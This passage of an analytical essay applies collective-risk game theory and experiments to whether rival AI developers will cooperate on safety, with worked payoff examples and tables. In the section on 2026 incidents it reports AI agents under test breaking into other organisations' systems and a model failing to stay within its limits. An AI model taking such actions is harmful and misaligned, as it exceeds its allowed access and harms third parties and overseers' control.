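The last column gives the probability that each developer, when all choose at the same time, must assign to any one rival being careful before its own care is worth 0.1. Five developers can cooperate despite considerable distrust, but a hundred would need to be almost sure of one another.

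Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, worked out the theory for airlines and computer networks. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline, and a virus that enters one machine can spread to a whole network. The network resembles the AI case more closely, because one failure can harm everyone. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the incentive to protect one more approaches zero.

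Heal and Kunreuther's players differ, so it matters who moves first. In one example with three airlines, a bomb costs 1,000 and screening costs two of the airlines 85 each. Screening is worth only about 71 to each of them while nobody screens, but at least 90 once the third and most dangerous airline does, so both follow. Heal and Kunreuther call a group a critical coalition if its change of policy leads everyone else to change too. If each player's carelessness harms all the others equally, the smallest such group consists of the players who do the most harm. In *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007), the smallest coalition is also the cheapest to win over.

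The same can happen with AI developers. Suppose that carelessness causes a disaster half the time at developer A and a fifth of the time at each of the other four. Being careful costs A 30% of what it would lose in a disaster, and costs each of the others 10%. If all five are careless, none gains by changing alone. If someone persuades A to be careful, the other four follow. If A refuses at first, two of the others have to be persuaded before the rest follow.

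In its policy, Anthropic uses a weakest-link argument to explain why it does not commit itself unconditionally. It argues that if one company paused while others pressed ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the example, that reasoning is correct for a developer with four careless rivals but wrong for one with only three. If all five developers rely on it, they all stay careless.

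The safe outcome is also less stable than in the threshold game. When everyone else is careful, a developer that abandons safety work raises the risk by 0.3, and a prize above about 0.29 makes that worthwhile.

### Between a step and a slope

An even decline and a step are extreme cases. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, studied the range between them. They placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each belonged to five overlapping groups of five and tended to copy neighbours who earned more. A group with S contributors and a target of T lost everything with probability

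r = tanh[(T − S)h]

if it fell short, and was safe otherwise. The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1, and h sets how steeply. When h is large, a near miss is as dangerous as no effort at all. When h is small, the risk is low even for groups far from the target.

With a moderate target of 2.6, which three contributors can meet, a steeper risk was better. At a contribution cost of 0.2, everyone free-rode when h was 0.1, many contributed when it was 0.8, and more did when it was 10. With a target of 4.5, which only a unanimous group can meet, the middle value was best:

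| | h = 0.1 | h = 0.8 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with four contributors | 5% | 38% | nearly 100% |
| Risk with three contributors | 15% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| Long-run result | Free-riders take over | Contributors take over | Free-riders take over |

The marginal-risk rule explains the failures at 0.1. No single contribution lowers the risk by more than about 0.1, half of what it costs. This is partly because a small h also makes the overall risk smaller, so these simulations don't separate the effect of the risk's shape from that of its size.

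The steep risk fails at the high target because of the grid. Contributors survive in clusters, and those at the edge of a cluster have free-riders in some of their groups. Under a steep risk those groups lose everything, so contributors at the edge do badly and nobody copies them. Under a gentler risk, contributors at the edge keep enough to do better than the free-riders beyond them, and the cluster grows. Chen and colleagues conclude that an ambitious target requires some leniency towards groups that come close to meeting it.

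Five developers in a single group have no clusters or edges, but a weaker version of the finding still applies if they choose best replies. Under the steep risk, with a cost of 0.2 and the running example's payoffs, a developer contributes only if the other four already do. With h at 0.8, the fourth contribution lowers the risk by 0.45 and the fifth by 0.38, so once three developers have committed, the other two contribute as well. When a danger calls for care from everyone, cooperation is easier to start if partial care also lowers the risk.

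### A sharp line in an unknown place

There may be a real threshold whose position nobody knows. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation, using 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few, everyone lost money. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

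In two versions, the students knew that the group needed 150 chips. The loss was €15 in one and between €10 and €20 in the other. In two further versions, the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel determined it after the students had chosen.

| | Threshold known, loss known | Threshold known, loss uncertain | Threshold uncertain, loss known | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
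| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average chips proposed for the group | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average chips bought by the group | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when the students were unsure of the threshold, even though they proposed higher targets, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't know it and the loss was €15, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. The two failures with a known threshold each came from one student who bought far less than promised.

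The marginal-risk rule explains the collapse. With a known threshold, a member's fair share of 15 chips costs €6, and withholding it leads to a loss of €15. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the ten members together, but only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 in avoided loss plus the €0.05 payment), so uncertainty turned the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

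If that explanation is right, cooperation should survive a little uncertainty about the threshold and fail once the uncertainty passes a definite point. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put that point at a range of 15.8 chips and compared narrower and wider ranges. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups removed the danger completely, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss.

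The five developers are better placed than these students. Suppose they think the threshold is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five contributors. Each contribution then has a one-in-five chance of being decisive, so it lowers the risk by 0.18, as in the even decline. At a cost of 0.1 they all contribute, and at 0.25 none does. If they have narrowed the threshold down to two, three or four, the second, third and fourth contributions each lower the risk by 0.3. Four developers can then sustain cooperation at either cost, one more than if they knew the threshold was three. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore prevents cooperation only when it makes each contribution worth less than it costs, which happens sooner in large groups and with expensive precautions.

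But the students at least knew the odds, whereas nobody can give AI developers a reliable range for the number of careful companies they need. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports an experiment on this kind of ignorance. Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally did harm, and it did the most harm when players did not even know the probabilities. Groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

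### Can an agreed line replace a natural one?

The economist Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when a natural threshold is known and the loss beyond it is large. Anyone who breaks the agreement brings the catastrophe on themselves. An agreed red line isn't enforced this way, because a developer whose model exceeds the agreed test score by one point has hardly changed the danger. The marginal-risk rule gives the developer no more reason to stop at the line than just before or after it.

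Governments have already tried setting such a line for climate change. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, they recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, but then pledged cuts that were almost certain to miss that target. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in their experiment, where students facing an uncertain threshold proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they gave. One accord can't prove that the cause was the same, but agreeing on a number clearly did not lead governments to make the effort needed to meet it.

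An agreed line can act as a threshold if the parties attach a consequence to crossing it. When risk declines evenly and the cost is 0.25, no developer contributes on its own account. But suppose all five agree to hold back, and each will stop contributing if anyone crosses the line. A developer that leaves then raises the risk by 0.9 rather than 0.18, and its payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.1, so the agreement has created a threshold of five. A one-in-ten chance that the others notice and respond in time is enough to deter a developer from leaving, so inspection is valuable even if it is far from perfect.

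The others' threat to stop if one developer leaves is believable in one sense, because once the agreement has failed, free-riding is each one's best choice at that cost. But the four that remain would have 0.57 each if they carried on without the leaver and 0.1 if they gave up, so they have good reason to make a new agreement among themselves. A developer that expects this will leave. The threat is more convincing when the remaining developers can't achieve much without the leaver, as when one careless company is enough to cause the disaster. Another option is a penalty that doesn't require the others to abandon the common effort. Barrett and Dannenberg say that countries need enforcement when a threshold is too uncertain for the fear of crossing it to deter them, and give as an example the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

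Anthropic's current policy contains a conditional promise of this type. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it has done so. If all the leading developers made that promise, any one of them could end the arrangement by failing to keep up. But if each waits for strong evidence about the others before acting, they may all wait indefinitely, so the promise works better for sustaining cooperation than for starting it.

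Others can rely on such a line only if they can tell when someone has crossed it. In the laboratory, widening the range of uncertainty about the line from ten chips to twenty was enough to end cooperation. Those figures do not translate to AI, but if a company cannot tell whether its model has reached a capability level the company itself defined, that level is probably too uncertain to sustain cooperation. It also matters who decides whether the line has been crossed. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that employees now designed the tests as they went along and sent the results to a chief executive with every incentive to release the model. Another replied that the earlier policy had not fully specified its tests either. Both may be right, and in either case a rival would have to trust the judgement of a company that gains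 from a favourable answer.

Developers could instead choose a line for its clarity. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can count calculations far more easily than it can measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and two rivals are likely to get the same count. But the number is only loosely related to danger. As training methods improve, models below the line can become more capable than those it was meant to catch, so the parties have to keep renegotiating where it should be.

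## Risk that the developers create themselves

AI developers build the systems that make AI dangerous, whereas a country cannot choose how sensitive the climate is. A constant r combines the actual probability of disaster with people's perception of it. It also does not separate out self-generated risk, the part of the actual risk that comes from the developers' own past choices, such as the models they have trained and the safety work they have skipped.

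Actual and perceived risk can move in opposite directions. A year without accidents could lower a developer's estimate of the risk from 5% to 2% while the actual risk rises above 30% because all five developers are training more capable systems.

### Three ways for behaviour to change risk

In the model by Wang and colleagues, risk builds up or drains away over time, depending on the share x of the population that contributes:

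dr/dt = r(1 − r)[μ₁(1 − x) − μ₂x]

Free-riders raise the risk at a rate set by μ₁, and contributors lower it at a rate set by μ₂. The cost of contributing also varies between a minimum and a maximum, rising with free-riding and risk and falling as more players contribute.

The climate model in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* has no such build-up. Perceived risk depends only on η, the share of groups that currently succeed:

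r = (1 − η)^σ

With σ at 0.5, the main setting, perceived risk is 1 when every group fails, about 0.7 when half succeed, and 0 when all succeed.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, let each free-rider add to its own group's danger. With d free-riders, the probability of disaster is

p = 1 − ρ^d

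In the main case, ρ is about 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75% with one free-rider and 94% with two. Some players, called protectors, contribute and also make an extra contribution to a shared defence. The defence works only if at least two of the five players in a group are protectors. It then cuts the risk by a fixed fraction for everyone in the group, including the free-riders.

The three rules lead to different long-run outcomes:

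| Model | Stable states | Is universal free-riding stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Universal free-riding at maximum risk and cost; at some settings, also one or two mixtures of contributors and free-riders | Always |
| *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* | One mixture, in which most countries contribute | Not at the main settings |
| Li and colleagues | Universal free-riding; universal contribution; with a good enough defence, also a mixture of free-riders and protectors | Yes in the main case, however good the defence |

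Universal free-riding persists in Wang and colleagues' model even at the highest risk, because one player cannot meet the threshold alone. The simulated groups have eight members and need five contributors, so a lone contributor gives something up without changing the outcome. The first of the five developers to contribute is in the same position.

In the 2024 climate model, the population can leave a state where everyone free-rides, probably because random changes of behaviour sometimes produce the one rich and one poor contributor that a group needs. The paper reports a perceived risk below 10% in the states where the population spends most of its time. This is hard to reconcile with its formula, which gives a perceived risk of 40% at the reported average success rate of 84%, so the claim that cooperation survives at very low risk warrants some caution.

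In Li and colleagues' model, a free-rider surrounded by other free-riders has little reason to start contributing. If a player with four free-riding companions does so, the chance of disaster falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Since a disaster costs the player 4, this reduction is worth about 0.01, while contributing costs a net 0.54. A lone protector bears a further cost of 0.4 and cannot start the defence, so the quality of the defence makes no difference when there is only one protector.

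A defence that removes more than about 53% of the risk creates a third stable state, but not a very safe one. If it removes 70%, the population settles at 55% free-riders and 45% protectors. By the model's formulas, an average group still faces a 46% chance of disaster. If everyone contributed, there would be no free-riders and therefore no danger.

The defence also weakens the reason to be careful. In a group where everyone else contributes and two are protectors, a player that switches to free-riding saves 0.54. Without the defence, it would expect to lose about 3 from the added danger. If the defence removes 90% of the risk, the expected loss is only 0.3. Free-riding leaves the player better off once the defence removes more than about 82% of the risk. AI developers that share a good system for containing accidents could similarly each rely on it to justify taking less care with their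 own models.

### Success weakens the motive and failure may come too late

Fear of disaster can keep people cooperating, but they become less afraid as cooperation succeeds. According to the 2024 paper, when players in laboratory games could see how their group was doing, they often contributed less in the last rounds if progress was good and more if it was poor.

In Wang and colleagues' equations, risk stops changing when the share of contributors equals μ₁/(μ₁ + μ₂). In one of their simulations, μ₁ is 0.7 and μ₂ is 0.3, so 70% contribute. The risk settles at about 22%, and about 81% of groups have the five contributors they need. If more players contributed, the risk would fall, contributing would no longer be worthwhile, and some would stop. If fewer contributed, the risk would rise and some would start contributing again.

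Five developers that choose best replies would have more trouble recovering. Suppose three contribute, and their work gradually reduces the danger that would follow if one of them stopped. Once that danger falls below 10%, a contributor is better off stopping. When one does, only two are left, and the danger starts to rise again. Even if it is back above 10% before anyone else reconsiders, the group recovers only if the next developer to reconsider is a free-rider, which happens three times in five.

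Cooperation that depends on fear tends to stall when the remaining risk is about as large as the cost of preventing it. At a cost of 0.1, developers have no selfish reason to push the risk below 10%, whereas at a cost of 0.02 they would keep reducing it until it reached 2%. Reducing the cost of safety work therefore lowers the risk that self-interested developers will tolerate. Making warnings stronger cannot do this once the warnings are accurate.

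The opposite feedback, in which failure to cooperate raises the risk and the higher risk leads people to cooperate again, depends on their noticing the change in time. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% in the first year and doubles annually, and the developers will act together once they believe it is above 10%. If they always know the current figure, they act at the start of the fourth year, when it reaches 16%, and the chance of a disaster before then is 13%. If their estimates are two years out of date, they act at the start of the sixth year, when it reaches 64%, and the chance of a disaster before then is 51%.

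A late alarm does not always lead to action either. The 2024 paper also models a "point of no return", a success rate below which countries treat the risk as zero because they think cooperation is no longer worthwhile. The results hardly change unless that point is set above 60%, because the population's success rate rarely falls below lower values. But once a group has decided it is too late, further bad news does not push it to act.

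Wang and colleagues recommend acting early because the outcome depends on where a population starts, and they suggest that a temporary subsidy may be enough to start lasting cooperation. For the five developers, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 to each of three contributors would start the effort. Once all three were contributing, each would be pivotal and would keep contributing without the subsidy as long as it believed the risk was above 10%.

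### Spending safety on speed

Developers can also respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. Suppose a developer plans to release ten increasingly capable systems, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Better safety methods then halve the danger of each release. The benefit depends on how many releases the developer now decides to make:

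| Releases | Risk of each | Total risk | Safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18.3% | – |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | None |
| 15 | 1% | 14.0% | About half |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | Nearly all |
| 25 | 1% | 22.2% | More than all |

When the risks are small, the total risk is roughly the number of steps times the risk of each. Extra steps therefore fully offset a lower risk per step when the number of steps grows in the same proportion as the risk per step shrinks. Speed alone does not cause this offset. A developer that makes the same ten releases in half the time still faces a total risk of 9.6%, unless rushing makes each release more dangerous or the developer uses the time saved to go further.

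Economists call this behaviour risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies it in a race between two states. Each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait and learn more. A disaster harms both states equally. In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, one state begins ahead, and each use of a weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The states' behaviour changes when the risk from using the most powerful version passes about 17%, and again at about 20%.

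With the paper's settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster works out as follows:

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits; both use their most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9% |
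| 16% | Both always use their most powerful version | 17% |
| 5% | Both always use their most powerful version | 5% |

Lowering the danger of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% quadruples the overall risk. Even lowering it to 5% leaves the overall risk slightly higher than at the start. Stafford and colleagues assume throughout that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, so the increase does not depend on the states failing to coordinate.

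The size of these jumps does depend on how few options the states have. With little between waiting and full deployment, a small improvement can tip a state from one to the other. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and four co-authors, in which companies trade safety against performance along a curve. A safety breakthrough lets them offer the same performance more safely, or more performance at the same risk. Competition can cancel the entire safety gain, but the announcement calls an increase in total risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because such an increase requires a safety gain at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins.

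The announcement gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples of a partial offset, where people take somewhat more risk but are still safer overall. There is no offset when a company already operates at the limit of what it can achieve, because it cannot use the added safety to gain more performance. Safety research may therefore help most where developers are least careful. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety improvements start to help sooner when rivals have more to fear from losing, because the rivals are already using the most dangerous versions.

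A company deciding whether to release a model faces something like Stafford and colleagues' choice between waiting and deploying, but it can reduce testing by degrees. A full reversal is therefore possible, though a partial offset seems the safer expectation where developers can adjust gradually. There is little evidence from AI itself. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones, but nobody can observe what they would have released without it.

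Lower risk might also prolong a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a safety limit that rises over time. The paper reports that the firms can keep racing indefinitely if risk is low, but not if it is high.

### Would a warning shot stop a race?

Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a serious but limited accident, often called a warning shot, would not make developers cooperate, contrary to what many people expect. The paper studies two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. It uses real-options theory, which puts a value on being able to postpone an investment.

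Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system is safe and D the damage if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- The country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The country that waits expects −(1 − π)D, because the disaster would hit it too.

The difference is πV − I, which doesn't depend on the damage, so a country goes first whenever πV is larger than I, however much damage a disaster would do. With a prize of 2, a deployment cost of 1, damage of 10 and a 90% chance of safety, going first has an expected payoff of −0.2. The country still goes first, because it expects −1 if its rival does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes a similar outcome among firms, which race when the market is above a critical size even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

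Tan adds that a warning shot could speed up the race. A country that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's sees an extra benefit of D(π_self − π_rival) in going first, because it believes it is sparing the world a more dangerous system. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the stronger its reason to go first. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

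The argument assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. Waiting then prevents nothing, which is the only reason the damage cancels out of the comparison between going first and waiting. If both might wait, holding back can avert the disaster, and its size matters again. A pivotal developer is in this position, as is a developer whose four rivals are all careful. In Tan's equation for safety, π rises with research time, so a mutual delay would make both countries safer, but the comparison holds research time fixed.

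Tan also treats a warning shot as news about D, the size of a possible disaster. An accident may teach developers more about π, the chance that their systems are safe, and π does not cancel. With the same prize and cost as before, the advantage of going first is:

| Believed chance of safety | If the damage would be 10 | If the damage would be 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% for its own system, 80% for the rival's | 1.8 | 5.8 |
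| 50% for both | 0 | 0 |
| 80% for its own system, 90% for the rival's | −0.4 | −4.4 |

An accident can therefore slow a developer down if it convinces the developer that its own controls are poor, even in the model Tan uses to argue the opposite. In the last row, greater damage makes the developer more willing to let its rival go first.

### The incidents of 2026

Developers received a warning of this kind in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Also in July, after the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during faulty tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

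Both companies changed their behaviour. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. These reactions count against the strongest reading of Tan's argument, that only a change in liability or in how the prize is divided can make a warning matter.

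But the race soon continued. Anthropic released a new model on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, about six weeks after it had linked its agents to the attack. Tan does not deny that an accident can briefly interrupt the race, but predicts that the pressure to go first will remain. The releases are consistent with that prediction.

It is also unclear how much of the reaction came from greater fear of a catastrophe. A company whose agents break into another business has to repair its testing systems, and it may face lawsuits, official inquiries and worried customers. These costs fall on that company rather than on everyone, so they do not cancel, and Tan's model predicts that they will deter it. A pause by an uninvolved developer would be better evidence about perceived risk. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a model over safety and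 security concerns, but the report does not establish that the July attack was the reason.

Of the later decisions, OpenAI's best fits the importance of π. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved a release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its limits. The tests gave OpenAI direct evidence about its own system, so it did not have to rely on a rival's account of the danger.

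Developers have reason to distrust such accounts. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two companies that each have private evidence about danger and can choose whether to share it. Each may set its risk threshold for acting too high because it fears losing its place in the race. Each may also suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. Warnings are most credible when the company receiving them is nearly able to check the evidence itself.

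### When awareness helps

The climate modellers' advice to raise awareness works best on a developer that underestimates the risk, knows its contribution would be decisive and has little to gain by racing. Suppose an incident raises its estimate from 5% to 20%, enough to justify the contribution of 0.1. By the earlier formula, a prize worth more than 0.375 of what the developer already has would still tempt it to leave. The same incident could therefore persuade a company with a modest market at stake but not one that expects to dominate the industry.

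Awareness of the risk does little to change the behaviour of a developer that already believes the danger is high but expects too few others to contribute. That developer needs evidence about its rivals' intentions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* similarly argues, based on its participants' behaviour, that unsafe choices can come from competition as well as from underestimating risk.

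The advice is most likely to backfire with a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rivals'. Telling that developer only that a disaster would be worse than it thought gives it a stronger reason to develop the technology first. Evidence that its own controls fail as often as its rivals' removes that reason, and evidence that they fail more often gives it a reason to wait. Tests that compare developers' systems in the same way could provide such evidence, but a public campaign about catastrophe cannot.

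## One institution for all or several smaller ones

Players who doubt the danger may still contribute if they are fined for free-riding. But an institution has to impose the fines, and players who pay for it end up worse off than those who only contribute. The advice to sanction locally comes from the results of Vasconcelos and colleagues, who compared one institution for a whole population with many small ones.

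### The model behind the advice

One hundred players meet in random groups of four. Each starts with 1, and a group needs three members to contribute 0.1 each. Besides contributors and free-riders, the model has punishers, who contribute 0.1 and also pay a tax of 0.03 towards an institution. If enough punishers support it, the institution takes a fine of 0.3 from every free-rider it covers.

An institution needs the support of a quarter of the players it covers. For a local institution, which covers one group, that means a single punisher. A global institution covers the whole population and needs 25. Players copy one another and occasionally switch at random, as in Santos and Pacheco's model. The long-run share of groups that met the threshold was:

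| Perceived risk | One global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, repeated the calculation for local fines at a risk of 0.2 and also got 56.6%. Vasconcelos was a co-author, so this is more a check on the arithmetic than an independent test. The paper also found that local institutions did better than a global one at every level of risk.

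### Why the global institution fails

The earlier formula for the advantage of contributing explains why the type of institution matters so much at a risk of 0.2 and so little at 0.5. In groups of four with a threshold of three, one player's contribution decides whether the group meets the threshold at most 44% of the time. At a risk of 0.2, the expected benefit of contributing is at most about 0.09, just short of its cost of 0.1. At a risk of 0.5, the benefit can reach 0.22, so cooperation needs little help from fines.

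At the lower risk, fines only have to make up a small difference, so local institutions need very few punishers. When about two-thirds of the population contributes, two punishers among the hundred players are enough. A free-rider then has a 6% chance of meeting at least one of them and expects to pay about 0.018 in fines, which makes contributing the better choice. Under a global institution, even twenty punishers have no effect on free-riders.

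If a global institution reaches 25 punishers, free-riders start to earn less than everyone else and nearly disappear. The punishers still pay a tax of 0.03 to fund fines that hardly anyone incurs. Contributors who don't pay the tax earn more, so punishers gradually copy them. Once fewer than 25 punishers remain, the fines stop and free-riding returns.

Local institutions have the same problem. At either scale, a punisher earns exactly 0.03 less than a contributor would in its place. Punishers decline slowly because this disadvantage is small. A punisher comparing itself with a contributor copies it 54% of the time, and a contributor copies a punisher 46% of the time. Random switches create new punishers, and in a population with hardly any free-riders, this balances the decline at about six punishers.

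Six punishers are far fewer than the 25 that a global institution needs. With local institutions, however, six are enough to make contributing the better choice whenever between 37 and 89 of the hundred players contribute. Some groups will have no punisher and therefore no fines, but the institutions in other groups will keep operating.

Much of the local advantage therefore arises because one player can found a local institution alone. If a group of four needed two punishers, six punishers in the population would expose fewer than 1% of free-riders to a fine, which is too few to close the gap. Vasconcelos and colleagues still found a local advantage in larger groups, where a quarter of the members is more than one player. They expected the advantage to vanish as groups approach the size of the population.

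### When the population is one group of five

When five developers share one danger, the group is the whole population, so the group size N equals the population size Z. A local institution then covers the same players as a global one, needs the same number of supporters and fines the same free-riders. The difference between 0.05% and 56.6% cannot arise in this case because there is only one institution to consider.

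That institution could still be useful. Under the rule of a quarter, five developers would need two punishers. Once both pay, a contributor earns 0.2 more than a free-rider in the same group, instead of 0.1 less. Fines can therefore influence five imitators, although the shared risk cannot. But each punisher still earns 0.03 less than a developer that contributes without paying the tax, so imitators will tend to stop funding the institution.

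Developers that choose their best reply may keep the institution going. When risk declines evenly as contributions rise and contributing costs 0.25, nobody contributes without fines, and each developer has an expected payoff of 0.1. If all five developers in a group are contributing, one that stops gains 0.07 (the 0.25 saved minus 0.18 in expected damage), so any fine above 0.07 is enough to prevent it. With the institution in place, the two developers that fund it have expected payoffs of 0.72 each, and the other three have 0.75 each.

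If either of the two stops paying, the fines end and the others have reason to free-ride. The developer that stopped would save 0.03, but its expected payoff would eventually fall from 0.72 to 0.1. Funding the institution is a smaller version of the original game. Both payers are needed, each would prefer that another developer took its place, and if nobody is paying, nobody gains by starting alone. But the benefit is now about twenty times the cost, so paying is much easier to justify.

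The developer does have to foresee that the others will stop contributing. If the institution works so well that no one is fined for several years, the developer may make a version of the imitators' mistake and conclude that the others would contribute without it.

The institution is sometimes unnecessary. With the sharp threshold of three, a cost of 0.1 and a risk of 0.9, three developers can sustain cooperation without fines. A developer equally likely to be any of the five then has an expected payoff of 0.94. If fines make all five contribute, a developer that also pays the tax gets only 0.87. It should pay the tax only if it thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that cooperation would collapse completely without the institution.

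Some models avoid the funding problem by assumption. In a model from *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, players first decide how severe punishment will be, and those selected to punish must do so. The paper acknowledges that this requirement sidesteps free-riding on punishment, since a selected player would earn more by refusing. Developers could similarly make paying the tax a condition of membership, but a developer could still decline to join.

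### Letting the payers choose

Disagreement about what the institution should do is another obstacle. Some players may be willing to pay for an institution that imposes fines, and others only for one that gives rewards. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which such players found an institution together and then vote on its purpose.

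Players meet in groups of eight, and six must contribute. At least two have to pay the tax of 0.03 for an institution to exist. If most of the payers favour fines, it fines free-riders, and if most favour rewards, it rewards everyone who contributed. A tie splits the money between the two. Garrido and colleagues compared institutions by the risk at which half the groups succeed, so a lower figure means that cooperation needs less fear to sustain it:

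| Type of local institution | Risk at which half the groups succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Fines only | 0.695 |
| Rewards only | 0.675 |
| Payers vote | 0.640 |

Elected institutions did best because the population could escape free-riding through either players who favour rewards or players who favour fines. All the improvements are modest, partly because the incentives are small. The institution spends twice what its members pay in, so with two payers it has only 0.12 to spend. Shared among six contributors, that is 0.02 each, less than the tax. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a single payment of 0.03 could impose fines of 0.9 on three free-riders.

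Garrido and colleagues modelled only local institutions, so their results don't show whether a single elected institution would do worse. The vote is also less like a negotiation than it sounds, because each payer always votes the same way and the mix of opinions changes only through copying and random switches.

One benefit of voting does not depend on having many groups. If an institution needs two payers, a developer that wants fines and another that wants rewards cannot each found their own, but they can found one together. Five developers able to negotiate could reach that compromise without a formal vote.

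### An experiment with a shared target

In the 2013 model, a group of four with three contributors is safe whatever happens in the other groups. *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* tested subgroups whose safety depended on the other subgroups. The 396 students played in groups of nine, and only the joint target of €180 counted, so a subgroup of three that had paid its full share of €60 was still in danger if the other two subgroups fell short.

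The game had four versions. Ten groups played it undivided. Of the divided groups, twelve could earn refunds, twelve could fine one another, and ten could do neither.

The refunds represented money that a community saves by using less energy. They began at €0.50 per player when a subgroup had paid in €52 and rose to €8 at €60, whether or not all nine reached the joint target. Groups with refunds collected more than undivided groups and, on average, more than the target. But this version both divided the groups and added refunds, so its success is not evidence that division alone helps.

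Fines made no clear difference to how much groups collected. A subgroup could vote by majority to take €2 from each member of another subgroup, at a cost of €0.50 to each of its own members. Players used this power about nine times per game, yet their groups collected no more than divided groups that could not fine. When two subgroups fined the third together, that subgroup paid more in the next round, but the effect soon faded.

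This seems to be because the fines also applied to people who had paid their share. If one member gave nothing and the other two gave the fair €2, a fine took the same amount from all three. The two fair players then averaged €1.97 per round, compared with €2.37 for players in a similar position without fines. Their lower payments cancelled out the extra money from free-riders.

The experiment doesn't contradict the 2013 model, in which fines fall only on free-riders and each group can make itself safe. In the experiment, fines also fell on players who cooperated, and no group could make itself safe alone. Either change could explain why the fines failed, though the players' reactions suggest it was the unfairness of fining cooperators. A fine on one careless AI company might therefore still work when the danger is shared. Restrictions on a whole country's developers, such as export controls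 on chips, are closer to the fines in the experiment because they affect careful and careless companies alike.

### What could "local" mean for AI?

Local institutions have an advantage in the 2013 model because each group can remove its own danger and because there are many groups, so an institution can fail in one and survive in another. Developers and governments could divide up the problem of AI safety in several ways, but none fully meets both conditions.

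#### An agreement among some developers

Some developers could make an agreement without the rest. If three careful developers are enough to neutralise the danger, an agreement among three can make everyone safe, but only if all three keep to it. But if each careless developer has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, an agreement among four of the five leaves its members with a 30% risk, and an agreement among three leaves them with a 51% risk. The members cannot remove all the danger themselves because some of it comes from developers outside the agreement.

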